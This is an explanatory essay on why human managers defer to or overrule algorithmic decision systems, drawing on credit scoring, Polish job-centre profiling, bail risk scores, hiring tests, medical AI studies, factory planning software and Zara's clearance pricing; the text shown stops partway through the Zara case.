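# Why managers defer to algorithmic decision systems, with high-frequency trading as the main case

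## Three reasons a manager follows an algorithm

A decision system is software that scores, recommends, selects or carries out a choice that a person used to make. Banks use such systems to grade loan applicants, shops use them to order stock, armies use them to draw up lists of targets, and trading firms let them buy and sell without a person's approval. In many of these settings a manager keeps the authority to decide otherwise. Deference means following the system's output while holding that authority, and an override means acting against the output. Deference can be sensible or harmful, but either way the file records only that the system recommended something and a person agreed.

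In an invented case, a credit manager at a regional bank has to decide whether to renew a haulage company's overdraft. The bank's software gives the company 36 points out of 100 and recommends refusal for anything under 40. The manager thinks the score is wrong. The company's figures fell last year when it lost its largest customer, but in March it signed a contract with a bigger one, and the software has no data on contracts. The manager is allowed to approve the renewal anyway, but refuses it. Approval would require a written justification for the head of risk, and the manager has thirty other files to finish before the evening. The justification would also have the manager's name on it if the company later defaulted, whereas a sound company that was refused would borrow elsewhere and nobody at the bank would ever know about the mistake.

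Accuracy could explain that refusal, if the manager has learned that hunches about new contracts usually do worse than the score. Time could also explain it, since a manager with thirty files waiting can't ring the haulage company's new customer. Or the manager may want cover, the protection from blame that comes from following the system.

Accuracy is often a good reason to follow an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. That average doesn't show that one bank's score for one haulage company is right, but it makes deferring to a formula a respectable habit. The other two reasons have nothing to do with whether the system is right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025)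 distinguishes people who "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make a proper one from people who follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

A manager may have all three reasons at once, and each calls for a different response. If the score really is better than the manager's judgement, deference is not a problem, and the bank's job is to keep checking that this is still true. If managers defer because they lack time, the bank can give each of them fewer files, or people can set limits in advance on what the software may do unsupervised. If they defer to protect themselves from blame, only a change in consequences will help, so the bank would have to examine bad refusals as closely as bad approvals. Giving credit managers more time will lead to few extra overrides if they defer because they fear the head of risk.

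Clerks at Polish job centres seem to have had more than one reason for following an algorithm. The centres used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that its role was to advise clerks on how to sort unemployed people into three groups. Clerks could accept or refuse the result, but early figures in Jedrzej Niklas's article *Poland*, published by AlgorithmWatch, show that they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Niklas attributes this mostly to lack of time, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Faith in the algorithm looks like a weaker explanation, because in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their day-to-day work and 80% wanted the system changed. An office's opinion of the tool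 is only indirect evidence of what a clerk believed about one person's score, and the figures do not separate lack of time from fear. Still, addressing both would have required more staff as well as a promise not to punish overrides.

### Cover and automation bias

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Unlike cover, it is an error of judgement and involves no motive of self-protection. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two usual forms: errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from it. In severe cases, people trust the system over contradictory evidence in front of them.

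In one of their examples, a driver makes this error through inattention, with no blame to avoid. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system himself. He wrote in an email that he got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

The credit manager, by contrast, already thinks the score is wrong, so following it is not automation bias, and training in how the software fails would change nothing. If nobody would ever learn who had made the decision, a manager with automation bias would still follow the score, but one who follows it to avoid blame would approve the overdraft.

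In real cases, the reasons are often hard to tell apart. Kahn and colleagues class the UK Post Office scandal as automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, and users accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them. But an organisation that has already prosecuted people based on its accounts also has a great deal to lose by doubting them. Both belief in the figures and self-protection would have led it to accept them, so the outcome alone cannot show which was at work.

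Following an algorithm also doesn't always protect a manager much from blame. In the experiment behind *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had received advice from a human or an AI. When a decision-maker followed selfish advice, the adviser's average responsibility score was 37.79 for a human and 35.74 for an AI. For prosocial advice, the scores were 37.50 and 34.95. The judges therefore assigned slightly less responsibility to the AI, but the differences were tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual answers, which was about 25 points. They punished decision-makers no less for following a human than for following an AI. These results don't show how much protection either adviser gives, but they are evidence against the idea that a machine is especially useful for shifting blame.

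Concern for reputation can even push a manager towards overriding the algorithm. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that a worker who always follows the software may look lazy, while one who rarely follows it may look hostile to new technology. In its online experiment, participants sorted images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. They cared how someone they had just met saw their choices, and this concern distorted their decisions even though it made them less accurate. Local norms matter too. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that going against the norm amplified regret, and that relying on AI still provoked more regret than relying on human advice. An override exposes a credit manager whose colleagues all follow the score, but following it may be riskier in an office proud of its own judgement.

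### Algorithm aversion

Some people make the opposite mistake and avoid an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion and tested it in five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In one study, participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast the class percentiles of real past students. The researchers first randomly assigned them to make 15 forecasts and learn the true results, see 15 of a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, do both, or do neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

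The model outperformed the humans in every study, yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this happens because people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In their driving example, someone who picks a slow route shrugs it off, but stops trusting the satellite navigation if it picks that route.

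The tendency is not universal. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes two findings from 2019. Logg and colleagues found that people prefer algorithmic judgement under some conditions, a preference they called algorithm appreciation. Castelo and colleagues found that aversion to algorithms is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.

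The participants in the admissions study also had no boss. Their pay depended on accuracy, so their choices show what they trusted. A manager in a firm can distrust a system and still follow it, because trust is only one factor in the decision. For the same reason, a count of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. A high count may come from managers with good private information or from managers who never regained trust in the software after one bad week.

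### Four stages of a decision

Whether a manager really had a choice depends partly on how much of the decision the software had already made. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the bank, software might collect the haulage company's accounts and payment history and turn them into a score, while the manager chooses between renewal and refusal and a clerk sends the letter. In high-frequency trading, where a firm's software trades for the firm's own account within millionths of a second, the software performs all four stages while the market is moving.

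A person who formally makes the final choice may not control the decision, as the Polish system shows. On paper, the system did the analysis and the clerk chose the unemployed person's group, but clerks overrode the system in fewer than 1 case in 100, so its analysis decided the group for nearly everyone. It used 24 data points, eight collected at registration and the rest in a computer-based interview. The group determined what kinds of help the person could apply for. About 30% of the unemployed were in the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, and local job centres in practice offered them little.

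Clerks could also have influenced the score at the interview stage, which a count of overrides would miss. The clerk had to match a person's open answer about the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 listed options, and could have steered the score by choosing an option with a desired result in mind. AlgorithmWatch reports that many local offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

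In the Post Office case the software did even less. It gathered and recorded accounting information, and people decided whom to prosecute. But once those people treated the accounts as beyond doubt, they took a shortfall as proof of theft and had little left to decide. A system used only at an early stage can determine the outcome when people at the later stages lack separate information or the will to use it.

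### Accountability sinks

So far the harm has fallen on people outside the organisation, who might be expected to complain. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies explains why complaints often have no effect. He uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or system decides and no person has to answer for the result. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later arrives to find the room not ready, and the desk clerk can offer a voucher but no room. The guest cannot reach the executive, who never learns what the cut did.

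In Davies's account, an accountability sink has to stop feedback from the person affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. His "fundamental law of accountability" is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it. At the bank, the haulage company knows about the March contract, the one fact that would correct the score. If the manager attributes the decision to the score, and the team that maintains the score never hears from customers, the bank will make the same mistake with the next company. The sink therefore makes the organisation's decisions less accurate, as well as leaving its customers without an answer.

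Polish law created such a break by giving unemployed people no right to learn how the system had reached their profile, challenge the result or demand that a human step in. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to use freedom of information requests and a court case to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, which it then published. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that an act of parliament should have set out the scope of the data, and the government then moved to abolish the system.

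A clerk who told a claimant that the computer had decided was passing on a score based on choices that officials had made elsewhere. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to carry out and found discrepancies that affected people's social and employment rights. They traced these largely to the labour ministry and the employment service rather than to programmers. The ministry had no direct authority over local job centres and could influence them only through legislation and the software it developed for them.

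In a later post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers create some sinks deliberately to protect themselves, while others appear because an organisation has industrialised its decisions, and the ordinary idea of accountability becomes hard to apply to a system. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One can blame engineers who ignored warnings about the rocket boosters' rubber seals, poor communication between their company and NASA, a shift in NASA's launch policy, or the competition for budgets that pushed NASA to keep a busy schedule. All of these explanations can be true at once, and who looks guilty depends largely on the level at which an investigator stops.

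The existence of a sink is therefore weak evidence of why a manager defers. The credit manager may be glad that the score protects them from blame, even if they had no part in arranging that protection.

### Questions for judging deference

A director, regulator or investigator can ask five questions about a case like the credit manager's. The first is how accurate the algorithm is, because sufficient accuracy may justify the manager's deference whatever the motive.

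1. Is the system more accurate than the manager, on cases of this kind and with the information each of them had?
2. What does the manager stand to lose by overriding and being wrong, compared with following and being wrong?
3. Could anyone have checked the output in the time available? If not, the inquiry should turn to whoever set the pace.
4. Has the system's reach grown since somebody last approved it, for instance from advising on a choice to settling it?
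5. Who answers for the result, and could that person have changed it? Without that power, the person may be what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

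## Testing whether the system's accuracy justifies following it

If a bank's credit manager defers to its loan software, the decision changes only when the two disagree. Anyone judging the deference therefore needs to know how often each is right in those cases. Overall accuracy, such as 90% for the software and 80% for the manager, doesn't show this.

### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose the software and the manager each answer yes or no on the same 1,000 applications, and their errors are independent. The manager is then right on 80% of the 900 applications that the software gets right, and on 80% of the 100 that it gets wrong.

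| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Manager wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The manager and the software disagree in 260 cases, and the software is right in 180 of them. A manager who always overrules the software makes 800 correct decisions. Never overruling it raises that to 900 but leaves 80 errors the manager could have corrected. Overruling it in 60 well-chosen cases, and being right in 40 of them, brings the total to 920, more than either could reach alone.

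Independence is a strong assumption, because a manager and software that read the same accounts will tend to make the same mistakes. At one extreme, the manager gets wrong every application that the software gets wrong, plus another 100. They then disagree in only 100 cases, the software is right in all of them, and the manager should never overrule it. At the other extreme, they never err on the same application, so they disagree in 300 cases and the manager is right in 100. With average accuracies of 90% and 80%, the software is always right in 100 more of the disagreements than the manager, but the manager could catch anywhere from none to all of its 100 errors. A manager who knows about a haulage company's new contract may therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one who reads only the accounts.

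Agreement between the manager and the software is also weaker evidence that they are right when they share errors. With independent errors, they are right in 97% of the cases where they agree. If the manager repeats all the software's errors, that falls to 89%, slightly below the software's own average. People may not allow for this. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), non-professional used-car buyers received AI advice with separate outputs for different kinds of data. The advice was 75% accurate whether or not those outputs agreed, yet participants still took agreement as a good sign. They never learned the true answers, so they could not discover that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

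### The override threshold

How sure a manager should be before overruling depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the manager is right in a particular disagreement, c1 the cost of wrongly following the software, and c2 the cost of wrongly overruling it. Following is a mistake only if the manager was right, so its expected cost is p × c1. Overruling is a mistake only if the software was right, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c2. Overruling is the cheaper choice when

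p × c1 > (1 − p) × c2,

which rearranges to

p > c2 / (c1 + c2).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half, and the manager should overrule the software whenever the manager is more likely to be right.

Loan decisions usually have unequal costs. Suppose that turning away a sound company costs the bank £6,000 in lost profit, and lending to one that defaults costs £54,000. When the software recommends refusal, a manager should overrule it only if more than 90% sure that it is wrong (54,000 / 60,000). When it recommends approval, the costs are reversed and the threshold is 10%. Managers should therefore need much stronger evidence to overrule a refusal than an approval. A bank that reports all its overrides as a single number can't tell whether its managers are doing this.

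The chance p has to take the software's output into account. In the example of 1,000 applications, the manager is right 80% of the time overall but in only 80 of the 260 disagreements, or 31%. If the software is right nine times as often as it is wrong, its disagreement divides the manager's odds of being right by nine. A manager who was 80% sure had odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 9, or 31%. The manager must have been 90% sure before seeing the score to still have an even chance of being right, and almost 99% sure to clear a threshold of 90%.

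That is a demanding standard for the manager who knew about the haulage company's contract. But the division by nine assumes that the software is 90% accurate on companies like this one. If its scores are little better than guesses for firms that have just replaced their largest customer, its disagreement should barely lower the manager's confidence, and a manager who was a little over 90% sure can go ahead.

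These are the bank's costs. A manager who wants protection from blame may face no personal cost for wrongly following a refusal. If so, c1 is zero, the threshold is 100%, and the manager never overrules the system.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas long before banks had such software. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert judges a case informally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the facts of the case. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the research that followed in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), and Dietvorst and colleagues cite their analysis for the average advantage of algorithms. The formula did substantially better in between 33% and 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts seldom did better in the rest. Grove and Meehl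 wrote in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula was almost always at least as good as the expert.

These contests between experts and formulas give a manager a good reason to start from the formula's answer. They provide weaker evidence about overrides, because they compare overall records. An expert who is less accurate overall could still improve on the formula by overriding it in the right few cases. Testing that requires data on people who saw a recommendation and could reject it.

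### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because half of the completed jobs lasted 99 days or less and the first weeks were spent on paid training.

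The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it. They estimated that the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information. They then examined 445 managers who had the test and hired 91,000 of 400,000 applicants. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Because some pools allow more exceptions than others, they divided each count by the largest number possible in that pool. The resulting rate averaged 22%.

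Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

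That result compares managers, while a second comes closer to comparing the applicants managers chose with those the system rated higher. Managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired the same person later. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence against hiring red applicants was firmer. Greens who were first passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Managers don't seem to have been giving up long service for faster work, either. Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour for about a quarter of all hires and found no sizeable gain from exceptions.

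The main weakness is that the firms recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has turned the job down appears to have overruled the test. The finding held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened, though still possible. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

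### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked how many decision-makers gain anything by overruling an algorithm. They studied bail judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The law gave judges almost the same task, which was to release most defendants while keeping such misconduct low. The data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

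The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 85% with the lowest scores had been released instead. Simply comparing misconduct rates would have been unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people even if they predict as well as the algorithm.

To answer that, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. The court's rota assigned judges to the cases in each shift more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants below successive risk scores to estimate the algorithm's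 results at each release rate.

They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may still have been right in many disagreements with the algorithm.

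The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so this wasn't just luck. To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode it about equally often. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

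Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way and differed mainly in how they used information it lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra information they used was helping them. The weaker judges performed worse than the model of their decisions.

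The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was much help in predicting misconduct. They were more lenient towards defendants whose files listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges made more use of drug and alcohol conditions and supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

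The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Banning overrides would have improved most of these judges' results but worsened those of the best judges. Ideally an employer would restrict only the people whose overrides do harm, but identifying them takes a lot of data. Even with about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to classify each judge reliably. A bank whose credit manager overrules the score thirty times a year cannot tell from outcomes alone whether those overrides do harm. But it can collect the reasons all its managers give for overrides and check which reasons predict repayment.

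These judges also had little opportunity to learn anything decisive. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A credit manager with time to phone the haulage company's new customer might do better.

### Evidence from medicine and newer AI

Studies in other settings mostly support the same conclusion, though the 90% figure itself applies to only one city. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and colleagues on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from treatment guidelines. But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more. *Man and Machine*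 (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in courts and finds that judges often override them, but that there is little evidence on when this helps.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements between people and AI, using 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. At these average rates, people using their own judgement would be right in 17 or 18 of the roughly 34 disagreements per 100 cases, while always accepting the AI's answer would make them right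 in 21.

The people in these datasets overruled too much because they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require them to. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using the recorded judgements, this beat ordinary advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right. But the procedure was worse at stopping the AI's errors, since the second person rejected only 47% of its wrong answers. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which a bank might accept for large loans but not for small ones.

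Doctors deferred much more in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026). They diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's recommendation, which differed from their first answer in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted it in 395 of those cases and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. The AI's recommendations weren't necessarily right in the remaining 71, because there were several possible diagnoses and both answers could be wrong. Professors were right more often when they rejected the recommendation (11 of 26 cases) than junior residents were (8 of 48).

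Trials with language models raise the harder question of whether the person adds anything. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a more structured method, in which 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system made separate diagnoses before the system summarised where they agreed and differed. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 75% with conventional resources to between 82% and 85% with the system. The system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combined results. The clinicians clearly benefited from the system,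 but there is no sign that their input made the diagnoses more accurate than the system's own.

More accurate software makes useful overrides rarer. If the bank's software improved from 90% to 99% accuracy and the manager stayed at 80%, with independent errors, the manager would be right in only 8 of every 206 disagreements. Those 8 could still be worth finding if following the software when it was wrong were very expensive.

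The way software presents its advice also affects whether people notice its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses followed the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The range was 25% to 31% for physicians who received the model's standard answer, and the rate was about 30% for those who received step-by-step reasoning. A manager who has been good at catching errors may therefore miss more of them after the display is redesigned.

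### When a good record misleads

All these comparisons depend on an accurate record of the system's performance, but a record can look good for reasons unrelated to skill, for example because the event being predicted is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers often use the area under the curve instead, which measures how well a model separates people who reoffend from people who don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One review of six pretrial instruments found scores between 0.64 and 0.73, which is useful but far from the certainty that "95% accurate" suggests.

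Organisations also tend to see outcomes only for the cases they acted on. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues first tried the simplest approach, which was to assume that no detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, and then that all of them would have. Under these two assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. They could narrow that range only because cases were assigned to judges almost at random. A bank that refuses every company scoring under 40 has the same problem, because it never learns which of them would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of these companies and follow the results, or assign files at random to managers who differ in how readily they approve.

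The system's advice can also distort the record used to judge its accuracy. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had access to the list when they chose, so the figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations by themselves can change bail judges' decisions. If a bank's managers defer to its score, their agreement isn't evidence that the score is right.

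The record may also measure the wrong thing. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) note in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the outcomes used to build algorithms often represent judges' goals poorly. A sentencing judge may consider remorse and just punishment as well as the risk of another crime. If an algorithm predicts only that risk, a judge who departs from it for another reason will look mistaken in a record of reoffending. Bail suited Angelova and colleagues' method because the law gave judges a single measurable aim. The bank's score might predict default within a year, although the bank cares about its profit from a customer over ten years.

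Test conditions can also favour one side. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia*, AI models' answers followed the guidelines for treating abnormal blood fats 91% of the time, against 72% for professors. But the models may have seen the guidelines in training, while the doctors had to answer without the references they would normally use. A fair test gives managers the information and time they have on an ordinary working day.

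Even a sound record shows only how accurate a system was in the past. The bail algorithm's developers updated it several times to reflect the city's changing population of defendants, and the city stopped using it in early 2020 when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. A trading algorithm's results from a calm year are weak evidence of how it will behave in a panic. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a mathematical rule for giving an AI more or less authority as evidence of its reliability changes. A bank can apply the same idea more simply by checking accuracy every month and deciding in advance how large a fall would require managers to review refusals themselves.

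Software that is accurate on average may also be working from old or faulty data in a particular case. A study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, cited in an earlier version of Angelova and colleagues' paper, found that staff on a child maltreatment hotline were more likely to override risk scores that the system had calculated incorrectly. The haulage company's score had a similar fault because it left out the March contract. If managers had to name the missing or incorrect fact whenever they overruled the software, the bank could check that fact immediately instead of waiting to see whether the company defaulted.

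## What happens when factory, warehouse and shop managers overrule the software

Factory managers have worked to computer-generated plans since the 1960s. Many of those plans come from material requirements planning, or MRP, which Joseph Orlicky of IBM set out in a 1975 book. Before MRP, a storekeeper typically reordered a part whenever the stock fell below a fixed level, whether or not anyone was about to use it. MRP calculates orders by working backwards from what the factory has to make. A plant with thousands of parts can't do that calculation by hand every week, so the people who used to decide what to order came to depend on the computer.

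### From a production schedule to dated orders

An MRP system uses a production schedule, a parts list for each product, stock records, and lead times (how long each part takes to make or buy). It starts with the finished product, subtracts the stock from the quantity needed, and schedules an order for the rest early enough to allow for the lead time. It then works out how many of each component that order requires and repeats the calculation for each one.

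Suppose a plant must have 100 hand trolleys ready at the start of week 10. Assembly takes a week, and each trolley has two wheels, so the assemblers need 200 wheels at the start of week 9. The records show 80 in stock. The system therefore orders 120 from the plant's own wheel shop, which takes two weeks to make them and so has to start in week 7. Each wheel takes one tyre and two bearings. Tyres take four weeks to arrive and bearings three, so the buyer has to order the tyres in week 3 and the bearings in week 4.

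But only 30 wheels are on the shelf. A worker scrapped 50 cracked ones and nobody changed the record.

| Item | Needed, by the records | Stock on record | System's order | Week to order or start | Order with the right wheel count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolleys | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| Wheels | 200 | 80 | 120 | 7 | 170 |
| Tyres | 120 | 20 | 100 | 3 | 150 |
| Bearings | 240 | 40 | 200 | 4 | 300 |

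One wrong figure has made three orders too small, and the people who receive them cannot tell. If the buyer checks the tyre order against the wheel order, the arithmetic is correct. A recount of the tyres would also find no error, because the tyre record is accurate. The assemblers discover the shortage in week 9, when they find only 150 wheels, enough for 75 trolleys. New tyres take four weeks, the wheels another two and assembly one more, so the last 25 trolleys are six weeks late.

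A buyer who felt uneasy and ordered 50 extra tyres would have corrected one of the three orders, while the worker who scrapped the wheels could have corrected all three by changing the stock record.

### Why a plant manager follows the plan

Other departments in a plant also follow the software, which gives a plant manager a reason to follow it that the bank's credit manager didn't have. If the wheel shop makes wheels for a different customer in week 7, the trolley assemblers have nothing to do in week 9 and the tyres sit in the yard. Even if the wheel-shop manager is right that the other customer is more urgent, the switch may do more harm than good. The override threshold should account for disruption to other departments, but the manager often can't see that disruption.

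Plants also commonly measure schedule adherence, the share of planned orders that a department completes on time and in the planned quantity. A wheel-shop manager who makes the planned 120 wheels scores 100%, even though assembly needed 170, while one who makes 170 has to explain the extra 50. Following the plan therefore offers some protection from blame, but the measure also stops departments from disrupting each other's work.

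### What operators stop knowing

To overrule a plan well, managers need knowledge that the computer lacks, and automation can take that knowledge away. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff described pulp and paper mills that had moved their operators from the plant floor into computerised control rooms. The operators had judged the process partly by touch, smell and sound. In the control rooms they worked from numbers on a screen, and many at first distrusted figures they couldn't check with their own senses. Zuboff argued that the new work required a different skill, reasoning about a physical process from data alone.

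An operator who can feel the pulp may notice that a sensor is wrong, but one who has only the screen will tend to make the same errors as the computer, much like a credit manager who reads the same accounts as the scoring software. Zuboff also noted that the new systems recorded what operators did. Managers could review a shift's decisions, so an operator might have to explain overruling the computer, which would once have gone unrecorded.

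Five years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who mostly watch a machine get worse at taking over from it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to step in when the automation fails. But skills fade without practice, and the operator usually has to step in when the process is behaving strangely and is harder to control. Bainbridge added that employers were relying on the first operators of automated plants, who had learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation would never get that experience.

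Bainbridge wrote about process control, and factory planners may lose the same kind of skill at a different rate or not at all. If they do lose it, comparisons of their accuracy with the software's are harder to interpret. After ten years of automation, a test may find that the software beats the planner partly because the planner has stopped practising. Deferring to the software would then be the right choice at the time, but it would also make the next planner's overrides worse.

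### Zara's clearance prices

Shops provide better evidence than factories on what overrides do, because several retailers have kept records of both the software's recommendation and the manager's decision. Until 2007, the Spanish fashion chain Zara set clearance prices manually and informally. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe the replacement they built with the company's pricing team. It forecasts demand, then uses the forecast to search for the most profitable set of markdowns. In a 2008 trial, it raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then extended it to other countries but let each country's manager set the final price. The company expected managers to follow the recommendations willingly because their incentive pay was proportional to revenue.

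Zara's managers often rejected the prices its software recommended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined the winter 2010 clearance in 56 countries. Managers accepted 61% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% where franchise companies ran them. Most departures from the recommendations were price cuts. The system commonly recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway, so the median recommended markdown was zero while the median chosen was about 20%.

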